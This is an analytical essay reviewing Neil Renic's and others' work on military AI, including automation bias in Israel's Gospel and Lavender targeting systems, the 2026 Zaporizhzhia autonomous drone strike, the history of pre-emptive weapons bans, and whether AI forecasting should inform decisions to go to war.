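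By then Israeli forces had killed more than 18,000 Palestinians. Renic and Schwarz had little evidence about how operators treated the Gospel's suggestions, and wrote only that the bias towards action had "likely" shown itself. Better evidence came in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender. Lavender reportedly listed some 37,000 people as potential targets (Moffett 2026, *Faster, not wiser*). One of Abraham's sources said that he and his colleagues acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male.

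This closely resembles authorisation. But Abraham also reported that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons, so the officers may have been obeying their commanders more than trusting a computer. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that Israel had already abandoned restraint. They argue that the speed and scale of these systems would make restraint difficult for any army, but a single war can't establish that.

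Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) extends the argument over a longer period. He predicts "moral deskilling", the gradual loss of ethical judgment among soldiers who no longer have to use it. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that people acquire virtues through practice. If machines make the hard decisions, experienced soldiers lose the habit of restraint and recruits never form it. Güneysu connects this to Kelman by suggesting that after a machine has had a run of successes, soldiers will follow its recommendations as if they were orders from a seasoned veteran.

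Most of the evidence for deskilling comes from civilian work such as nursing. Nigel Biggar has objected that soldiers will simply be "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott consider the military version of the claim speculative. Güneysu answers that a pattern found in other professions will naturally recur in armies. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs to be tested on soldiers.

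Gaza is a poor test of Renic and Schwarz's argument. Güneysu sees early signs of deskilling in Israeli soldiers who ridiculed the dead, but skills should take years to fade. Mockery is also part of the hot-blooded cruelty that Renic and Schwarz contrast with systematic killing. Güneysu admits that further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation in Gaza came from AI. He also drops their caution about historical comparisons, writing that Kelman helps to explain how killing by autonomous weapons "is not different from" the mass murders of the Nazi bureaucracy. Renic and Schwarz deny this. Organisations with very different aims can use similar procedures, and the Nazis aimed to exterminate people.

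### The exchange with Heller

Heller and Renic are colleagues at Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies and disagree on friendly terms. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) restates the test Heller had proposed two years earlier. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with international humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thinks machines may outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He considers soldiers a low standard because fear, fatigue and cognitive biases distort their decisions, and training does little to correct this.

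In their 2024 reply to Heller's original article, Schwarz and Renic object to his comparison of soldiers with machines and to his forecast. They argue that programming a weapon in advance is a different act from deciding in the moment to kill someone. Heller had pointed out that soldiers sometimes fire into a suspected enemy position without knowing who is there, but Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person. They add that the law of war presupposes people who are flawed but can take responsibility for what they do, so it makes no sense to score soldiers and machines on the same scale.

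They accuse Heller of basing his forecast on a comparison between real soldiers and imaginary machines. He took a figure of 94.78% accuracy in object recognition from a company's own material, and another figure, nearly 95%, from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure is much of a guide to performance on a battlefield, and Heller concedes that corporate claims deserve suspicion.

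Heller replies that most of these complaints apply to soldiers too. Soldiers misidentify people, and their training is unrealistic because no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. He argues that much of the law depends on visible facts such as a uniform or raised hands, so a machine could often follow it without understanding anyone's mind.

Heller then complains that Schwarz and Renic never make clear whether better machine performance would matter to them. In some passages they reject any comparison between people and machines, but in others they suggest only that the machines will perform worse. If they would oppose the weapons regardless, they must accept the deaths of civilians whom the machines would have spared. If better performance would change their minds, the dispute is about facts, and Heller does not dispute the principle.

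### What better machines would change

Schwarz and Renic's objection from dignity doesn't depend on how well autonomous weapons perform. *Crimes of Dispassion* nearly answered Heller in advance by arguing that the danger is these weapons' inability to meet moral standards, rather than how often they fall short of them. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, likewise insists that lawful conduct isn't always ethical. Anyone who treats the objection as decisive has to prefer soldiers to machines even if the soldiers would kill thirty civilians in a necessary operation and the machines would kill ten. Schwarz and Renic don't defend that choice in their reply.

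By contrast, their complaints about poor data, brittle software and misidentification depend entirely on performance and would lapse if the machines became good enough.

The strongest part of their case is the argument from Kelman about what people do when killing becomes quick and easy, and better machines would resolve only some of it. An army with a system that identified every militiaman correctly might then add the militia's cooks as targets, and then the people who telephone them, because each further strike would take little effort. Heller says that trusting a machine too much does harm only when its recommendations are wrong. But a system can match people to a category perfectly and still kill the innocent if its owners have drawn the category too broadly. Heller's test could also miss a rise in the number of strikes, because it compares a soldier and a machine in the same situation.

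This part of the case can still be tested, because it implies that armies with such systems will loosen their targeting standards more than similar armies without them. If the records showed otherwise, Renic and Schwarz would have to withdraw it. *Crimes of Dispassion* explains why machines would make war more violent, although Heller complains that Renic and Schwarz never do. Their reply to him leaves most of the explanation to a footnote and a few closing remarks.

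Their claims about computer vision quickly became outdated. In the 2024 reply they wrote that it performed poorly in bad weather, with changing viewpoints and with low-quality images, and worst of all at recognising what people are doing. They relied on a 2020 survey and a 2024 paper on detecting violence, and expected some of the problems to ease. By January 2026, front-line drones in Ukraine were increasingly attacking without human control in the final stage, according to Charter 97's *NYT: AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine*. By August, both armies were using AI in several drone models to finish an attack after a pilot had selected the target, according to Kramer (2026) in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Both had also tested drones that select targets themselves.

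Computer vision is therefore good enough for armies to rely on in combat, at least for following a chosen target. Recognising that a man is surrendering, or carrying a shovel and not a rifle, is a different task. The studies that Schwarz and Renic cite are too old to show that machines still fail at it, and the use of drones in Ukraine doesn't show whether they do.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that human operators had sent the drone to the station, and that it chose its exact target on its own once it was close, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said this would be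 the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Autonomous drones had reportedly killed soldiers before. A Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten of them killed two Russians near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered.

The evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drone acted alone is fairly good but comes largely from one side of the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's findings, says the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside such drones, and Ukrainian officials say the unencrypted code showed what the drones had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs.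 However, Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) was presenting both the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia deaths as established fact.

If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia has been testing autonomous weapons on civilian sites in a city. This would support Renic and Schwarz's complaint that defenders of the technology ignore the records of the states most likely to use it. Moffett argues that the three civilians were not the target, but that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. The people who chose that category of target would then be to blame, which is consistent with Baker's view that humans remain responsible for what these weapons do.

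The strike can't settle much else. The drone was apparently looking for tanks, so the deaths didn't result from an algorithm classifying people as enemies. Its known failure was in steering around a building. Heller's test requires a comparison with a human pilot, but nobody can say whether one would have cleared the wall. The published accounts don't describe how the launch crew thought about their work, so the case can't test Kelman's theory. UN monitors verified that at least 437 civilians died in the war that month, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2026). The strike's three deaths are less than 1% of that total, too few to show whether autonomous weapons are making the war more or less dangerous for civilians.

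## Regulating weapons and using AI to decide on war, 2022 to 2026

One of the oldest hopes about military technology is that a sufficiently terrible weapon will end war because nobody will dare to start a war. Renic calls this idea the "Superweapon Peace" and criticises it in "Superweapons and the myth of technological peace", which appeared online in November 2022.

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, and the machine-gun inventor Hiram Maxim believed something similar, according to The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War* (2021). Fraser (2020), in *The 19th-century origins of nuclear deterrence*, describes a more aggressive version in stories by Jack London and other novelists, in which one nation invents a weapon so powerful that it can impose peace on everybody else. Fraser links these stories to later thinking about nuclear deterrence.

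The First World War disproved the idea that dynamite and machine guns would deter war. A weapon deters only leaders who expect to suffer from it, and many in 1914 expected a short war that they would win. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Renic, since no two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war and defenders of deterrence credit the bomb for this. According to the Centre for Military Studies' *CMS Researcher Neil Renic publishes the article* (2022), he still regards the hope that weapons will prevent war as utopian and argues that it helps to legitimise the use of these weapons.

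The nuclear arms race gives him some support. Pelopidas and Renic note in *The Tragedy Trap* (2024) that the American defense secretary estimated in 1964 that 400 strategic nuclear weapons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union. Three years later the United States had 31,000 nuclear weapons. The promise of peace did little to limit how many were built, though this doesn't refute deterrence. People who promise that a new technology will prevent wars should therefore have to explain what happens if it doesn't.

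### Regulating a weapon before anyone uses it

States can also try to restrain weapons by law, but it is hard to know when to act. As David Collingridge described in 1980, governments can control a technology early on, but they then know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 ICRC blog post, Renic recommended acting in the "viability window", the short period when a battle-ready weapon is clearly coming but nobody has used it yet.

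In a talk at Oxford, Renic used six historical cases to compare regulation before a weapon's first use, during its early use and after long use. He and Sarah Percy then focused on three early attempts at regulation in "A matter of time" (2025).

The oldest is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which 19 states renounced explosive bullets. It applied only to wars between the signatories, which left Britain free to use such bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded on impact instead of exploding, so the declaration's wording did not cover it. Other governments pointed to its similarity to explosive bullets and banned expanding bullets at The Hague in 1899. Britain had accepted the ban by 1907.

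The 1899 conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused to ratify it in the first place, but wanted it extended because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. Lawyers drafted further rules in 1923, but the major powers never adopted them. States didn't agree on a set of rules for air attacks until 1977.

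Sweden and Switzerland proposed banning blinding lasers in 1986. Most governments dismissed the weapons as science fiction until early 1995, when advertisements for two of them appeared. By then, campaigners had compared the lasers to the gas that blinded soldiers in the First World War. States banned them later that year. A general belief that they had little military use made the ban easier to agree.

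Early regulators have no victims to point to, so they must draw on outrage over older weapons, as the laser campaign did. They may also misjudge how the technology will develop and write rules that cover too much or too little. Percy and Renic answer that later lawmakers can repair an imperfect rule, and that a weapon, once regulated, rarely becomes completely unregulated again. Even a failed attempt can provide wording and precedents for a better one.

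The dum-dum bullet fits this account well, because its critics did rely on the earlier declaration. The bombing case is much less convincing. Air forces destroyed cities for decades after 1899, and the memory of that destruction may explain the rules of 1977 better than the expired ban on bombing from balloons does. The argument may also be impossible to disprove, because if every failure counts as preparation for a later success, no outcome can show that an early attempt was wasted. Percy and Renic do admit that regulation can unravel, as nuclear arms control has.

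They concede that the campaign for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons appears to have failed, since crude versions are already in use. They think controls may still follow if the weapons shock people or disappoint the armies that buy them. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the laser ban, met in Geneva but couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of such rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states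 agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status.

The Zaporizhzhia deaths four months earlier might have shocked governments into acting, but they didn't. This fits Percy and Renic's view that shock is rarely enough without a receptive audience. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes that willing states leave the consensus process and write their own treaty, with a deadline and majority voting. The main military powers wouldn't be bound at first. By Percy and Renic's account, the treaty could still be worth having, though its value might take decades to appear.

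### Two principles that look like forecasts

In *Tragic reflection, political wisdom, and the future of algorithmic war* (2024), Renic examines how AI could affect leaders' decisions about whether to use force. A decision-support system might estimate a president's chance of winning a war or predict how an enemy would respond to a missile strike. Renic accepts the usual worries about automation bias and deskilling but considers them too narrow. He argues that fast, inflexible and overconfident systems would also make leaders less aware of how badly violence can turn out, and so make unwise and immoral wars more likely.

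Renic (2026) develops the argument in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* through two principles. Under "reasonable prospect of success", part of *jus ad bellum*, states should not start a war they will probably lose, even for a good cause, because it would ruin many lives and achieve nothing. "Probability of escalation" comes from *jus ad vim*, a newer and disputed set of moral rules for limited force short of war, such as a single missile strike. Daniel Brunstetter, who has written a book on *jus ad vim*, argues that a limited strike should replace a larger war, so leaders shouldn't order a strike that is likely to start one. Renic has some sympathy with critics who think *jus ad vim* makes force too easy to justify, but he values this principle.

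Both principles seem well suited to AI because they call for estimates of probability. A machine could apparently calculate the chance of winning from data, whereas deciding whether a cause is just requires moral judgment. A machine also has no grievances or desire to impress colleagues.

Renic concedes that human leaders are bad at deciding whether to go to war. They have done so out of revenge, fear and frustration, and they habitually overestimate their chances of winning. Experts can also underestimate a country's chances. In February 2022 Russian and Western analysts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly, and some thought Kyiv would fall within hours. A Ukrainian government that trusted them might have surrendered, but three years later Russia still hadn't achieved its aims.

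### Can a machine estimate the chance of winning?

Renic first objects that AI will give poor answers, partly for technical reasons. Biased data produce biased analysis, language models generate false information, and an opaque system's mistakes may be harder to find than a person's.

His deeper reason is that military success has no common scale. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or merely surviving as an independent state. A system that learns from past wars would compare outcomes that may have little in common. Much of what decides a war is also hard to measure. One public index ranks 145 militaries by equipment, finances, geography and resources, but nobody can score luck or the will to fight this way. In Vietnam, for example, American planners underestimated how long their opponents would endure.

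The lack of a common scale is a good argument against a single "chance of success" score. It is a weaker argument against forecasting in general, because a government can ask separate questions about Crimea, the occupied territory and Ukraine's survival. Luck is no special obstacle either, since probabilities allow for it. The will to fight is hard to estimate, but human advisers have to guess at it too. The important question is whether AI guesses better than they do, and the evidence on that has changed quickly.

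Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals won by about 20 points a question. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. An AI also won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

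In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the claim.

Results on armed conflict are less encouraging. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) includes a test of GPT-4o on 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It predicted no escalation in any of them, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A second language model predicted escalation every time in the most neglected conflict zones. A simple statistical model predicted all five escalations using eleven numbers about recent events, without data identifying the country. But its score implies about 17 false alarms, which could be dangerous if a government treated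 each one as a reason to strike first.

The test used an old model, GPT-4o, and only five escalations, so it provides little evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Older conflicts are also a poor test of newer models, whose training data may include the outcome. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this problem by using a conflict that began after the models' training ended.

The tournament results weaken Renic's technical complaints. Good AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled people on general questions, and almost certainly better than a leader who badly wants a war. Nobody has shown that this holds for decisions to use force. A president considering a strike needs to know what the enemy will do with or without one, and only one of these forecasts can ever be checked. Tournaments mostly score predictions about events the forecaster doesn't control, so a good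 record in them is only indirect evidence that a system could advise on a strike.

### The question of a just peace

Renic's second objection would apply even if the forecasts were excellent. He fears that AI systems built for efficiency will encourage leaders who rely on them to treat war as an engineering problem. Leaders would then ask how likely they are to win, but neglect to ask what sort of peace they want and how much suffering it is worth.

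His clearest example is Libya, where NATO's victory over the Gaddafi government in 2011 was never in doubt. Renic expects that a decision-support system would have confirmed this, but the country then collapsed politically and slave markets eventually appeared there. He argues that the prospect of success must mean the prospect of a just peace, which includes at least some dignity for the defeated. Likewise, in Vietnam, better numbers than the body count would not have led American leaders to adopt a more modest political aim or take the country's history and culture seriously.

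These cases show that leaders can ask narrow questions without AI. NATO governments could have asked a forecaster, human or machine, how likely Libya was to have a working government in five years. An accurate answer might have made them hesitate. Renic needs to show that AI makes leaders less likely to ask such questions, but he offers historical analogies instead of evidence about leaders who use AI. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and comparing the questions they raise.

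He is more convincing when he says that some of these questions have no technical answer. A system might estimate that a war would free a province and kill 40,000 people, but it can't determine whether freeing the province is worth that many lives, and a precise figure may lead people to think the hardest question has been answered. Renic makes a similar criticism of some revisionist philosophers, who in his view try to turn an open-ended argument about war into a theory with definite answers.

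### Limited strikes and the pull towards action

Renic anticipates the objection that no government will let software decide whether to start a major war. He thinks AI is more likely to influence decisions about limited force, such as a special forces raid or a temporary no-fly zone, and that the risk of escalation matters most in these cases. Small clashes have often grown into wars that neither side intended, as each side responded to the other.

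Renic recognises that AI could predict an adversary's response faster than any human staff, and without the panic and rage that drive escalation. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler have argued that combining machine analysis with human empathy could help leaders manage even a nuclear crisis.

Renic worries most about how such a partnership affects the people in it. Human beings have an "action bias", a tendency to do something when doing nothing would be wiser. Goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive, even though staying put would sometimes work better. Renic argues that digital interfaces can make this bias worse by accustoming users to a pattern of action. An official shown four ways to strike, each with a percentage beside it, can easily forget the option of not striking. He cites the 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets as a warning, though he admits that the parallel isn't perfect.

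The parallel is rather loose. Those officers were approving thousands of targets in a war that had already begun, whereas a cabinet considering a strike on another country usually has more time and hears from people who disagree. A designer could also put "do nothing" at the top of the screen, or require the system to present the case for it. Action bias is therefore a reason to design such systems carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify excluding AI from the decision.

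Renic makes three recommendations. He wants governments to leave some slack in their procedures, so that people have time to deliberate when something happens that the software can't handle. His example of a system with too little slack is the supply chains that collapsed during the pandemic. He also wants governments to test for the points at which officials are no longer inclined to reason morally or able to overrule the machine. Finally, he says leaders should stop expecting technology to solve the dilemmas of war.

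### Tragedy as a warning and as an excuse

Renic calls that attitude a "tragic sensibility". It means accepting that foresight is limited, that uncertainty is permanent and that unchecked ambition is dangerous in war. A leader with it would treat an 80% chance of victory with suspicion and think hard about the other 20%.

The idea can seem at odds with *The Tragedy Trap*, in which Pelopidas and Renic complain that there is too much talk of tragedy. They define a tragedy as a destructive outcome that people help to cause but couldn't foresee or couldn't avoid, when they had very little freedom to act. They argue that leaders use the word for harms that could have been foreseen and avoided, and so escape blame.

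Pelopidas and Renic use Barack Obama as one of their main examples. Three days after he took office, two drone strikes he had authorised missed their targets and killed 14 people, including civilians. He was reportedly angry, but he later expanded the programme. He went on to speak as if he had discovered its dangers gradually, and journalists portrayed him as an anguished man with little control over events. Pelopidas and Renic argue that he knew the dangers from his first week and had other choices, such as stricter rules on whom to target. They make the same argument about the nuclear arms race, because scientists and officials warned of the bomb's destructive power before anyone had built one, and governments went ahead despite knowing this.

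The two positions are compatible if they apply at different times. Before using force, a leader should be modest about what he can predict and control. If someone warned him, he shouldn't claim afterwards that nobody could have known. Pelopidas and Renic allow for both positions by distinguishing a healthy awareness of tragedy from a fatalism that treats every disaster as inevitable.

The more Renic stresses the limits of foresight, the easier it becomes for a leader to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. Forecasting systems might make that claim harder to defend. A president who received a written estimate that a strike had a 40% chance of starting a war could hardly call the war unforeseeable later, though he might blame the system if the estimate had been 5%. Renic pays more attention to the ways AI could weaken responsibility than to the record it might leave of what leaders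 were told.

### Advice for the Australian army

Renic has since taken some of these concerns to the armed forces, editing a 2026 special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* with Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey on military AI and how Australia should govern it. Assaad and colleagues describe growing pressure on middle powers to innovate faster and shorten their regulatory procedures. They ask whether the AI arms race is as inevitable as people say and, if so, what that would permit Australia to do. They also ask who will bear the extra risk, and answer that in war it is too often innocent people.

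The twelve articles cover safeguards at every stage from research and design through procurement and testing to use. For example, Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin write about responsible procurement, and Damian Copeland writes about the legal reviews that international law requires for new weapons. Australia develops military technology with the United States and Britain through the AUKUS partnership. Partners may have different legal duties and testing standards, and it may be unclear which of them is responsible when a shared system fails.

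These measures are practical, and several would help with Renic's worries about targeting, but they are less likely to apply to the systems he discusses in his articles on going to war. Software that advises a cabinet isn't obviously a weapon, so a review of new weapons could miss it, and the army that buys and tests AI for the battlefield may have no say over what ministers use.
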